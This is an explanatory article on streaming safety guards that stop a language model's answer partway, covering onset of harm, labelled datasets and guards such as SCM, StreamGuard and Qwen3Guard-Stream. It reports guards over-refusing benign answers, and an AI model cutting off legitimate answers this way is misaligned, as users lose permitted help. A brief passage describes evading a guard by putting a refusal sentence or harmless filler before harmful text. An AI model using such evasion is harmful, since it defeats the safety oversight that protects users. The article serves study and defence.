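# Stopping a language model's answer partway: effects on harmful content and on legitimate answers

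## What happens when an answer is stopped before it ends?

Early stopping is a safety measure for services that run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. While the model is producing an answer, a second program, the guard, scores the text for harm. If the score rises too high, the service ends the answer there, and the user gets only the beginning. This is meant to withhold dangerous content, but it can also cut off a legitimate answer, leaving the user with a fragment of something useful and occasionally one whose meaning differs from that of the full answer.

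Language models produce text in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives rough averages for English of four characters to a token and 75 words to 100 tokens. At each step the model takes the user's request together with the answer so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until it draws a special token that marks the end. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the step as

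yₜ ~ p( · | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ), t = 1, …, T

where x is the request, yₜ the token at position t and T the length of the finished answer. No token depends on the ones that come after it. The first fifty tokens of an answer are therefore the same whether the model goes on for another thousand or the service pulls the plug at fifty.

A service can wait until the model finishes an answer and then send it all at once, as OpenAI's API does by default. This makes users wait longer for long answers, so chat products usually stream the text, showing it as the model produces it. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns that partial text may be harder to evaluate, and streamed output therefore harder to moderate.

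The guard is a classifier separate from the model, and often far smaller. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes one with 0.8 billion parameters that outputs, after every token, a probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It takes the request as context, because "Sure, here is the recipe" is alarming after a question about explosives but not after one about soup. The guard scores one token while the model generates the next, so it slows the stream only if its step takes longer than the model's. On one data-centre graphics processor, a step for 64 answers in parallel took 23.7 milliseconds. The paper divides this by 64 to get 0.37 milliseconds per token per answer, which measures the processor time the guard uses. Each answer still has to wait the full 23.7 milliseconds for a score, so a model that generates more than about 42 tokens a second per answer would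 get ahead of this guard.

The stopping rule determines, based on the scores, whether to end the answer. The simplest rule ends it as soon as a single score reaches a threshold. The application around the model carries out the decision.

### Waiting for the whole answer, or checking along the way

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "full detection" for cases where the guard scores only the complete answer. A streaming service that works this way can hold the whole answer back until the verdict is in, which loses the benefit of streaming, or show the text at once and withdraw it afterwards, by which time the user may have read all of it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between display and verdict an exposure window. The moderation scores that developers can request from OpenAI along with an answer also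 arrive only after the full output is available, even when the text streams.

In partial detection, a guard repeatedly scores the prefix of an unfinished answer, meaning the text generated so far. Yu and colleagues treat full detection and token-by-token checking as two ends of a range of checking schedules. For a 400-token answer, full detection makes one check, at token 400, while token-by-token checking makes 400. Their own guard checks at the end of each sentence. Frequent checks catch harm sooner, but the guard has to judge from less text. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could open a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

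Both approaches are in use. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of guards in two forms. One checks complete text, and the other scores every token, with a modest loss of accuracy. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs partial detection on its own models. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stream ends when a classifier detects a policy violation midway, and the response contains the text up to that point and a code for the reason. Amazon's Bedrock service is more cautious by default. Its guard checks each chunk before the user gets it, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

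### One answer, token by token

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether cleaning products work better in combination, and the model is on its way to this answer of 17 tokens: "Some people mix bleach with ammonia for a stronger clean, but that releases poisonous gas." The stopping rule ends an answer at the first score of 0.85 or more. With invented scores in brackets, the stream runs:

Some (0.01) people (0.02) mix (0.09) bleach (0.34) with (0.36) ammonia (0.72) for (0.70) a (0.71) stronger (0.78) clean (0.86)

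The score stays below the threshold for the first nine tokens. It crosses the threshold at "clean", two tokens before the warning would have started, and the application closes the stream. The model has already produced the next token, a comma, which the application discards. The user sees "Some people mix bleach with ammonia for a stronger clean", a grammatical sentence that reads as a household tip.

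Now raise the threshold to 0.90 and let the same answer run on:

, (0.80) but (0.49) that (0.40) releases (0.31) poisonous (0.22) gas (0.10) . (0.03)

With the threshold at 0.90, no score is high enough to stop the answer, so the user gets all 17 tokens. A full-detection guard that gave the finished answer the same closing score of 0.03 would have passed it at either threshold, so the error at 0.85 comes entirely from checking early. Lenin and colleagues describe two errors that streaming adds to the ordinary ones. The guard can fire on a prefix that would have remained safe, as it does at 0.85, or it can fire only after the user has already received unsafe text.

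### Blind stops and content-triggered stops

Guards are not the only reason answers break off. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the codes that its interface returns with every response. One means that the model finished naturally. Another means that the answer hit a length limit set by the developer, and another that it filled the context window, the total amount of text the model can handle at once. These last two are blind stops, since they fall at a point that has nothing to do with what the text says. The code "refusal" marks a content-triggered stop, the work of a safety classifier. (When the model itself declines in ordinary prose, that is a finished answer, and Anthropic's interface reports it as one.)

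A stop, blind or not, leaves a prefix of the answer. If it falls at position s, the user can have at most y₁ … yₛ, which the model had drawn anyway. The model may draw a different answer if asked the same question again, so this claim applies only to the answer that was stopped. A length limit of ten tokens would also have ended the bleach answer at "clean", leaving an identical fragment.

Over many answers, though, length limits and guards stop text in different places. A length limit cuts an answer at a fixed length, while a guard cuts it where the text looks most harmful. In a legitimate answer, that will often be just after the writer has named the danger and before the qualification. Evidence about texts cut at arbitrary lengths is therefore only a partial guide to how guards affect meaning. Anthropic suggests that developers add a notice to text that ran into a limit, saying that the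 output is incomplete, but in *Refusals and fallback* it tells them to discard any partial output from a refused answer. A refusal can also come before the first token, leaving no partial output.

### The possible outcomes

Whether a stop was right depends on the answer as it would have read in full, which nobody has at the moment of stopping.

| The answer in full | When the stop comes | Name | What the user can end up with |
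|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Before any harmful text | Stop in time | A harmless beginning |
| Harmful | After harmful text has appeared | Late stop | A beginning with leaked text in it, unless the service held that part back |
| Harmful | Never | Miss | The whole harmful answer |
| Benign | Never | Completed answer | The whole answer, unchanged |
| Benign | At any point | False alarm | A fragment, or nothing |

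Kavumba and colleagues measured the three harmful rows on 813 unsafe answers. The largest version of their guard, StreamGuard, stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The test data mark the sentence in which harm begins but not the exact word, so the researchers counted any stop up to the end of that sentence as on time. Some of the 92.6% are therefore presumably late by the table's stricter definition. The test also contains no benign answers, so a guard that cut every answer at its first token would score 100%. On a separate set of benign answers whose wording overlaps with dangerous requests, the largest version of StreamGuard raised false alarms on 4.5%.

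### Why an answer that runs to its end stays the same

The entry "unchanged" in the fourth row of the table is true word for word. *FreoStream* (2026), a paper on another token-level guard, defines the guard's output at each token as a safety judgement plus one of two actions, continue or block. Neither action replaces a word or makes one less likely. The probabilities p in the formula for generation are the same with or without the guard, so if the software makes the same random draws and no stop occurs, it produces the same answer. This follows from how the system works and needs no experiment. A slow guard can still delay the words.

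Methods that act on the model give no such guarantee. Safety training changes p itself, for every request. Guards can also supply a signal for this training. The Qwen Team used the whole-answer form of its guard as feedback for retraining a model, and the streaming form to intervene in a model's output without changing the model. Li and colleagues used their guard's token scores in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, the model scored 5.61 out of 10 after the ordinary form of this training and 5.42 after the form with token scores. Li and colleagues call the helpfulness comparable, but two models with similar average scores could still word every answer differently.

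Other methods change how tokens are sampled without changing the model's parameters, for instance by lowering the probability of risky tokens at each step. In the bleach example, this might replace "ammonia" with "other products", and every later token would then depend on the altered phrase. The resulting answer could be better or worse than the original, but in either case the reader would see no break in the text to show that a harmless answer had been changed.

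The guarantee for external guards applies only to a single answer, given its request and the conversation before it. After a refusal, Anthropic requires developers to reset the conversation or to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, so the model's next answer starts from a different history. Developers can also have a second model take over, and for about an hour the interface may then send later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement. Those later answers can finish uninterrupted and still differ from what the original model would have produced. Guards can also change the mix of topics among completed answers. If a guard interrupts answers about drug doses more often than answers about pasta, drug doses will make up a smaller share of the completed answers, even though each of those answers is intact.

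The guarantee does not cover benign answers that a guard interrupts. The usual measurements count these answers but do not record the condition they are left in. Yu and colleagues report that their guard flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point in the stream, on test sets heavy with dangerous-sounding topics. At that rate, about 74 of every 1,000 such answers would not reach the reader as the model produced them. In the 7.41% figure, an answer cut off after "Some people mix bleach with ammonia for a stronger clean" counts the same as a pasta recipe that loses its last line.

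## Where in an answer does harmful content begin?

Stopping an answer can withhold only the text that the user has not yet received, so the harm it prevents depends on where the harmful content starts. Lenin and colleagues call this point the onset and define it as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe under the guard's policy. The onset is zero if the answer opens with a dangerous procedure, but if the answer first restates the question and adds a caveat, the onset is where the procedure starts.

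Let o be the number of tokens before the onset, s the number the user has received when the stop comes, and T the length the answer would have reached. Counting everything after the onset as harmful, as Lenin and colleagues do in their training labels, the stop has these effects:

leaked text = max(0, s − o) tokens

harmful text withheld = T − max(s, o) tokens

When o is zero, harmful content begins at the first token, so every token the user sees is leaked text. The service can prevent this only by refusing based on the request alone, before the first token, or by holding text in a hold-back buffer until the guard has checked it. When o is large, the guard can check text before the harmful content begins, and the user can keep the harmless beginning.

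### How researchers mark the onset

Most safety datasets label only the complete answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that such a label does not specify when the harm begins, so their guard has to estimate this during training.

Human annotators can mark where harmful content begins. For the test set in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team split answers into sentences, and annotators picked the first sentence in which the content becomes unsafe or controversial ("controversial" means that the harmfulness depends on context or policy). The team used sentences because annotators often disagree about the exact token. After it dropped answers with inconsistent annotations, 813 answers remained, plus 569 that include the model's reasoning before the answer.

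Annotators can agree on the sentence where harm begins and still disagree on the token. An invented answer might open, "Sure, the easiest way to read your partner's messages is to install a hidden tracking app." One annotator might mark "read", which gives away the aim, another "install", where the instructions start, and a third "hidden". A stricter annotator might mark "Sure". In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group's Sing Team argues that harm often lies in a combination of words and their context, so a single token has no stable label. People can mark tokens in clear cases, as annotators did for *NExT-Guard* (2026) in 300 answers, but the researchers had picked answers in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate.

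Language models can label far more text than people can. The Qwen Team used them to label where harm begins in the training data for its streaming guard. A range of models wrote continuations for every prefix of an unsafe answer, and the team's whole-answer guard judged the results. This first test counts a prefix as unsafe if at least 85% of its continuations are unsafe or controversial, a threshold that matched human labels well in pilot experiments. The test can put the onset too early, because some models will write something harmful after almost any opening. A second model therefore judges the prefix alone and is told not to guess what comes next. The onset is the first token at which both tests find the text unsafe.

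Kavumba and colleagues also sample continuations, but they train their guard to predict how harmful the continuations are on average, and they don't use an onset. "To build a bomb, first you must" comes before the onset because it contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high score if most continuations would give them.

To label FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 requests and answers, Li and colleagues had a language model classify each sentence, then used a simple rule to mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. They had first tried two other methods, but neither produced labels they found reasonable. One compared each token's probability under a safety-trained model and under its uncensored counterpart, and the other had a model delete as few words as possible to make the answer harmless. The Sing Team later inspected FineHarm by hand and found substantial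 noise in its fine-grained labels. The labelling instructions may be partly responsible, because they cover sensitive sentences as well as harmful ones, and one of their examples of a harmful sentence is only a statement that harmful steps will follow.

Researchers can avoid searching for the point where harm begins by constructing answers around a known one. For the second of two training corpora for the guard HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so they know exactly where the two meet. The harmful piece can still open with a few neutral words, so the harm itself may begin slightly after that point. The Sing Team built its test set, SingStreamBench, in a similar way, putting background information or a disclaimer before an unsafe answer, or combining one unsafe question with up to three safe ones. A model then labelled each answer's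 first sentence, its first two sentences together, and so on until it judged the text unsafe. The full set has 2,428 samples, including a core of 210 that were manually verified.

### What the datasets contain

| Dataset | Unsafe answers | Source of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | 12,677, all to harmful requests | A language model for sentences, a grammatical rule for words | 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words are harmful |
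| Qwen3Guard test set | 813 | People, by sentence | The first unsafe sentence is the first sentence in 91% of answers |
| HaloGuard 2.0, first corpus | 144,721 | A model judge that quotes the first unsafe passage | 2.2% have safe text before the harm |
| HaloGuard 2.0, second corpus | 53,282 | Built in | 51.2% have safe text before the harm |

The 91% figure comes from a footnote by Kavumba and colleagues, who used the Qwen Team's test set to time their own guard. They note that the marked sentence typically opens with neutral words, so the figure does not mean that 91% of the answers are harmful from the first word.

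FineHarm seems unusual among safety datasets. More than half of the sentences in its harmful answers are harmless, and Li and colleagues found the harmful words spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. They concluded that a guard trained on FineHarm is unlikely to learn to use position as a shortcut for detecting harm. The Sing Team, by contrast, criticizes existing safety datasets for a strong positional bias, because most unsafe answers turn harmful near the start.

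Much of the conflict disappears once the two quantities are kept apart. FineHarm's percentages measure how much of an answer is harmful, while the others measure where the harm starts. An average harmful answer in the FineHarm row has 21 sentences, of which about 10 are harmful. If each sentence had a 46% chance of being harmful, independently of its neighbours, the first harmful one would be among the first three sentences in 84% of answers. An even spread of harm therefore goes together with an early onset. (Real harmful sentences presumably cluster, which would make some onsets later.)

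The labels also treat the text after the onset differently. One FineHarm answer covers four tasks in order: sorting numbers, a poem about the ocean, steps for breaking into someone's email, and an omelette recipe. Li and colleagues label each sentence separately, so the recipe can count as benign. Under the rule Lenin and colleagues use, every token from the email steps onward is unsafe, including the recipe, because the guard classifies the whole prefix, which still contains those steps.

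If harmful sentences were spread exactly evenly, the first sentence would be harmful in about 46% of FineHarm's harmful answers, still only half the rate in the Qwen Team's test set. Length may account for part of this difference, because a short answer has little room for a preamble. Harmful answers in FineHarm average 416 words. The Qwen Team drew on public datasets that include BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with human safety labels. Figures from Yu and colleagues imply that unsafe answers in BeaverTails average only about 90 tokens, or some 65 words.

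Which model writes the answers probably matters more. Safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe text, so researchers who need thousands of examples use other models. The Qwen Team generated unsafe training answers with base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse. Lenin and colleagues used models with reduced safety tuning for the harmful answers in their first corpus, and remark that such models "tend to start answering immediately". The 2.2% largely reflects this choice of models. With a figure that low, the guard could do well in training by judging the request and ignoring the answer, so they built the second corpus. They chose the 51.2% in that corpus by design, so it doesn't measure how often harm starts late.

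FineHarm also includes answers from a model that readily complies with harmful requests. Of the 14,064 harmful answers that Li and colleagues first collected, 5,726 came from an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the rest came from an existing dataset, WildGuard. But many of the requests were jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful question in something else. If a request hides its harmful item third in a list of four, the harmful content will start late in the answer even when the model complies immediately.

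### Answers that turn harmful late

Harmful content can follow a caveat. In another FineHarm example, the answer opens with a statement that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for readers who are determined to do it anyway. The text before "However" would be unobjectionable as an answer on its own.

Lenin and colleagues treat partial refusals in much the same way. Their example opens with "I can't help with that, but here is how it is generally done". If a procedure follows, the answer is unsafe despite the refusal, and its onset is where the procedure begins. Their first corpus contains 33,431 answers that partly refuse and partly comply, but only 3,122 unsafe answers with any safe text before the harm. Most of the mixed answers must therefore either count as safe overall or have an onset at zero.

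Gradual drift is harder to label. Lenin and colleagues describe an answer to a benign question about pesticide toxicity that, after several paragraphs, starts explaining how to synthesise a pesticide. Each sentence may be only slightly more specific than the last, and they concede that people sometimes disagree about where analytical detail becomes a usable procedure. For such cases, Yu and colleagues add an "uncertain" label between safe and unsafe, which a service can respond to by either continuing to monitor the answer or intervening. They expect harmful content to build up gradually especially in answers with long stretches of reasoning.

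Drift is also the kind of late onset most likely to be missing from datasets. The Qwen Team removed answers with inconsistent annotations, and Lenin and colleagues excluded answers in their first corpus from training when two judges disagreed. Both steps make the remaining labels more reliable, but they probably also make onsets look sharper, and perhaps earlier, than they are.

### A blind limit of 100 tokens

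Suppose a service has no guard and ends every answer after 100 tokens. Three answers would each have been 500 tokens long without the cutoff. One is harmful from the start, one would have turned harmful after 300 tokens, and one is benign.

| Answer | Leaked text | Harmful text withheld | Harmless text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset at token 0 | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | None |
| Onset at token 300 | None | 200 tokens | 200 tokens |
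| Benign | None | None | 400 tokens |

The limit withholds twice as much harmful text from the first answer as from the second, but the user still sees some harmful text in the first answer and none in the second. It also withholds four fifths of the benign answer, as it would for any benign answer of that length.

If we replace the limit with a guard that always fires ten tokens after the onset and never raises a false alarm, the first user gets ten tokens, all of them leaked text. The second gets 310 tokens, the last ten of them leaked, so the guard does slightly worse than the blind limit on this answer. The third gets the whole answer.

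The measured effect of the 100-token limit would depend heavily on the dataset. The limit could leave only harmless text in at most 2.2% of unsafe answers in HaloGuard 2.0's first corpus and at most 51.2% in its second. On the Qwen Team's test set, the maximum is about 9%, since a first sentence rarely runs past 100 tokens. A researcher who tested only on HaloGuard 2.0's second corpus could conclude that a crude length limit makes half of all harmful answers harmless.

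No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report where harm begins in the harmful answers that real users receive, so it is unclear which figure comes closest to a live service. Those answers come mostly from safety-trained models, which may hedge before they comply, so late onsets could be more common than in the first HaloGuard corpus. Jailbreaks that make the model open with "Sure, here is" would make late onsets less common. Attackers could also change the distribution by adapting to the guard. Lenin and colleagues report that attackers could get past an earlier version of their guard by putting a single sentence of refusal, or long harmless filler, before the harmful part.

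## Can a guard recognise harm in an unfinished answer?

Most guards are trained on finished answers. A service can check an answer midway by running such a guard on each prefix as if it were complete. Li and colleagues name two open-source toolkits that do this. When they tested the approach, it caught nearly all harmful answers but also stopped a large share of legitimate ones.

### The training gap

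Li and colleagues made guards by fine-tuning Qwen2.5, an open family of language models, to classify complete answers from FineHarm. They then tested each guard on held-out FineHarm answers, using both the complete text and successive prefixes. They also trained their Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), which they designed for prefixes, on the same data. The table gives the share of benign answers that each guard let through.

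| Parameters | Trained and tested on complete answers | Trained on complete answers, tested on prefixes | SCM, tested on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 96.8% | 87.6% | 96.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2% | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| 7 billion (7B) | 93.3% | 63.2% | 97.7% |

Of the roughly 1,620 benign answers in the held-out set, the 7B guard trained on complete answers cut off about 600 when it judged prefixes, and SCM-7B cut off about 37.

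The 7B guard caught 98.4% of harmful answers from prefixes, slightly more than SCM-7B did, but its problem was wrongly flagging benign answers. These results don't show the failure Li and colleagues attribute to ordinary guards, which they argue stop harmful answers late because they judge better with more text.

There are two likely reasons. The guard was trained only on complete texts, so it scores "Some people mix bleach with ammonia for a stronger clean" as if that were the entire answer. It also scores each answer hundreds of times, while a full-detection guard scores it once, so it has many more chances to make a mistake. FineHarm's benign answers average 216 words, or about 290 tokens, and the 7B guard's stopping rule ended an answer at the tenth token that scored 0.9 or more. Ten tokens are about 3.5% of 290, so a guard can score 96% of a benign answer's prefixes correctly and still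 cut it off.

The 63.2% figure probably overstates the gap. Li and colleagues tried thresholds up to 0.9 and rules that waited for up to ten high-scoring tokens. The 7B guard did best at the most lenient setting of each, so an even more lenient rule might have let more benign answers through. The 7B guard was also the weakest of the three on complete text, which suggests that its training went less well. ModernBERT, a smaller model of a different design, fell only from 96.9% to 90.7%. But every guard they tested did worse on benign answers when given prefixes instead of complete text.

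### How SCM learns from prefixes

SCM starts from the same Qwen2.5 models. They read from left to right, so the internal representation at token t depends only on the request x and the tokens y₁ … yₜ. One pass over a complete answer therefore gives a training example for every prefix in it. A small layer called the token scorer turns each representation into a score:

cₜ = P(harmful | x, y₁ … yₜ)

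FineHarm has a harmful or harmless label for every token. The token loss is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for confident mistakes. It equals −log cₜ if the token is labelled harmful and −log(1 − cₜ) if it is labelled harmless.

A guard trained only on these labels might do little more than pick out suspicious nouns and verbs. SCM therefore has a second small layer, the whole-answer scorer, which uses the representation at the last token to predict the label of the complete answer. Its output is c_whole. Li and colleagues describe this as giving the token scorer knowledge of the future. The token scorer has no access to future tokens, but it shares its representations with the whole-answer scorer, and training adjusts them so that the representations of early tokens contain information that helps predict the complete answer's label.

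The third part, the logic loss, ties the two scorers together. If the complete answer is harmful, at least one token in it should be harmful too. With c_max for the highest token score in the answer, the loss is

L_logic = −log(1 − c_whole + c_whole · c_max)

Suppose the whole-answer scorer gives 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2. The bracket comes to 0.28 and the loss to 1.27. If one token scores 0.95 instead, the loss falls to 0.05. The total that training minimises is

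L = α · L_token + (1 − α) · L_whole + β · L_logic

where α and β set the balance.

Li and colleagues also want the reverse to hold, so that a benign answer contains no harmful tokens. The formula barely enforces this. With c_whole at 0.1 and c_max at 0.9, a clear contradiction, the loss is only 0.01. Most of the pressure against false alarms has to come from the token labels. Their tests without the logic loss fit this reading at two of the three sizes. SCM-7B without it let through 99.3% of benign answers, up from 97.7%, but caught only 92.4% of harmful ones, down from 97.2%. The logic loss mainly makes the guard more willing to flag something. (At 1.5 billion parameters, removing it made both figures worse.)

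Much of the guard's accuracy seems to come from the token labels. When the researchers set α to zero, leaving only the whole-answer label in training, the guard raised frequent false alarms. The training gap therefore appears even in a guard whose design suits prefixes.

After training, the token scorer runs alongside the model without the whole-answer scorer. SCM-7B stops an answer at the fourth token that scores 0.7 or more.

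### How well SCM does

Li and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For harmful answers, precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the guard flags. SCM scored 95.6, 97.9 and 97.5 out of 100 at its three sizes. The ordinary guards, which judged complete answers, scored 95.7, 98.2 and 92.8, so judging from prefixes barely lowered SCM's scores on this test.

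The guard also stopped harmful answers early, half of them within their first 10% and over 80% within their first 30%. On average, it stopped them 18% of the way through. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so the user would see roughly 75 words.

These results all come from held-out FineHarm answers, which were labelled by the same language model and grammatical rule as the training answers. This makes some findings less informative than they look. For example, the rule marks only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. Li and colleagues take the fact that SCM stops mostly at verbs and nouns as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects, but a guard that had only learned to imitate the labels well would show the same pattern.

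SCM's score of 95 or more evidently doesn't carry over to other data. *NExT-Guard* reports an average F1 of 74.5 for SCM-7B on three outside collections of answers, counting only the harmful class. Differences in policy must explain much of the drop, since none of the nine full-detection guards in the same comparison averaged above 78.0. SCM's near-parity with full detection may well carry over to other data.

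### Detecting harm or forecasting it

A guard's score for a prefix can measure how harmful the text is so far, or it can predict how harmful the full answer will probably become. "To build a bomb, first you must" would get a low score under the first definition and a high one under the second.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-level version of the Qwen Team's guard, detects harm in an unfinished answer. Its training labels come from the two tests described earlier, one on sampled continuations and one on the prefix alone. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the first token to pass both tests and all later tokens get the complete answer's label, while all earlier tokens are labelled safe. The guard is a language model with extra output layers that give each token a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and, where relevant, a category of harm. To avoid reacting to a single token,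 it flags an answer only after two tokens in a row are rated unsafe or controversial.

Annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 unsafe answers, and about 86% of the guard's first flags fell within that sentence. Answers that include the model's reasoning were harder, because reasoning is long and loosely structured. In those answers, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases. Overall, the guard scored about two F1 points lower than the team's full-detection guard.

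The small loss comes with a large reduction in the number of tokens the guard must read. The Qwen Team also simulated the alternative, in which the full-detection guard rereads the answer from the beginning after every 32 new tokens. On that schedule, the guard reads 2,896 tokens for a 400-token answer, about seven times as many as a guard that reads each token once, and the ratio grows with the answer's length.

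StreamGuard, the guard built by Kavumba and colleagues, forecasts. Its target for a prefix is the expected harm of the complete answer:

V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = E[ h(x, y₁ … yₜ, continuation) ]

Here h is the score, from 0 to 1, that a full-detection guard gives to the completed text, and the expectation runs over the ways in which the answer might continue. Nobody can list all of these, so the researchers estimate the value by the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing M random continuations and averaging:

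v̂ₜ = (1/M) · Σₘ h(x, y₁ … yₜ, continuation m)

They used four language models and drew four continuations of each prefix from each model, so M is 16. If 12 of the 16 completed answers score 1 and the others 0, the target for that prefix is 0.75. Estimates from 16 draws are rough. When the true value is 0.5 and every score is 0 or 1, the typical error is about 0.12. Training over many prefixes should average out much of this error. The target for the complete answer is its label.

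The targets are assigned to pieces of text rather than to one model's tokens, so the same data can train guards built on other language models.

The StreamGuard timing figures given earlier come from the same 813 answers. Kavumba and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard-Stream on those answers and tried several ways of making the forecasts. The last column gives false alarms on the separate set of benign answers.

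| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, counting controversial text as unsafe | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, continuations from one Llama model only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| StreamGuard, continuations from one Qwen model only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
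| StreamGuard, harm of the worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, harm of the mildest continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard performs slightly better than Qwen3Guard-Stream at this size, with about the same rate of false alarms. At the next size down, StreamGuard had a higher false alarm rate, 6.0% against 4.9%. The two guards also differ in their underlying language models and training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in performance is due to forecasting.

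The lower rows show that a forecast depends on which model writes the continuations. Replacing a Llama model with a Qwen model changes the on-time figure by eight points. With more pessimistic forecasts, the guard stops more harmful answers on time but also interrupts more benign ones.

### Stops before any harm has appeared

A forecasting guard can stop an answer that contains nothing harmful yet. This is the best outcome if the answer would have become harmful, but if the forecast is wrong, the user loses a legitimate answer.

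Accurate forecasts would at least limit how often this happens. Suppose each score were the true probability that the answer will turn out harmful, and the service stopped every answer at its first score of 0.9 or more. Then at most one in ten of the stopped answers would have turned out harmless. A detection score provides no such limit, because it assesses only the text so far, and a later qualification could change whether the answer is harmful.

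The forecasts have to be right for the model that is answering, but StreamGuard's come from four other models. After "To build a bomb, first you must", one of those might go on to give instructions, while a model with strong safety training might write "understand that this is illegal and extremely dangerous". The forecast is then too high for the second model, and the limit of one in ten no longer holds. Kavumba and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They advise against source models that make every generic opening look risky, and also against ones that refuse so often that they hide the risk. But to get well-calibrated forecasts, a service would need to sample continuations from its own model, and do so again whenever the model changed.

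A forecast of harm is also harder to check afterwards than a detection. A person can check a detection by reading the fragment, but a forecasting guard may be right to stop an answer while the fragment is still harmless, so neither the user nor a reviewer can tell from the fragment whether the decision was right.

Forecasting the rest of an answer can prevent false alarms as well as cause them. The sentence "Some people mix bleach with ammonia for a stronger clean" looks harmful on its own, but a guard that predicts a warning will follow may let it pass.

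*FreoStream* uses a forecast to check a guard's flags before stopping an answer. A small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scores every token. When it flags possible harm, a verifier, which is a copy of the same model with extra training, summarises how the answer is likely to continue, reasons about the text as a whole and judges whether it is safe. The service stops the answer only if both models find it unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but benign requests answered by GPT-4o, the average rate of over-refusal fell from 28.4% with the original guard to 7.2%. Without the verifier it was 28.7%, so the improvement comes from the verifier. With answers from DeepSeek-R1, the rate fell from 19.4% to 9.4%.

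The verifier can only cancel stops, so it should let some extra harm through. With GPT-4o, the share of successful jailbreak attempts was 12.5% with the verifier and 12.0% without it, a difference that seems small. The verifier also delays the decision to stop. It can write up to 1,024 tokens before it decides, and the model keeps generating in the meantime, so the user can keep reading unless the service holds that text back.

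Guards meant to detect harm also stop answers before any harm appears. For the 300 answers with hand-marked onsets mentioned earlier, *NExT-Guard* compares the position of the first harmful token with where each guard stopped the answer. SCM-7B and the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to stop too early. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, with the guards reacting to single keywords instead of the context.

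The results for Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 answers also support this. About 86% of its first flags fell inside the marked sentence. Kavumba and colleagues, who also counted earlier flags as on time, found scores between 87.9% and 91.0% for its six versions. If the two teams' counts are comparable, the difference of two to five percentage points consists of flags before the marked sentence. Such flags were possible in only 9% of the answers, because the marked sentence came first in the rest. Between about a fifth and a little over half of that 9% would therefore have had an early flag.

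NExT-Guard needs no token labels. It starts from a full-detection guard and uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. The researchers pick the features (typically 32) whose activity best separates unsafe from safe samples. As an answer streams, the guard scores each token with a weighted sum of those features and stops the answer if the score is high enough. Its stops matched the hand-marked onsets more closely than the other two guards' stops did.

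If this holds up, a guard trained on complete answers would already contain a usable signal about unfinished ones, and its weakness would lie in the final step that turns its internal state into a verdict. The accuracy figures are not decisive. NExT-Guard averaged 84.3 on the three outside collections of answers, against 77.0 for the best other streaming guard, but its whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and no competitor passed 64. On BeaverTails it did worse than SCM-7B.

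### A guard for a frontier model

The guards described so far are research systems or open releases, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic developed for Claude, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The guard is meant only to keep the model from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that sets out permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses these rules to write large numbers of harmless and harmful examples as training data for the guard. Anthropic can change what the guard blocks by editing the rules and generating new examples.

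The system has two parts. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier scores the answer at every token. The output classifier learns to predict the label y of the complete answer from every prefix of it:

L = λ · L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

BCE is the same cross-entropy penalty as in SCM, pₜ is the predicted probability of harm after token t, and L_next is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps training stable. At first, pₜ is the score at token t. Over the first three quarters of training, it gradually becomes the highest score up to token t, because a service can't undo stopping an answer.

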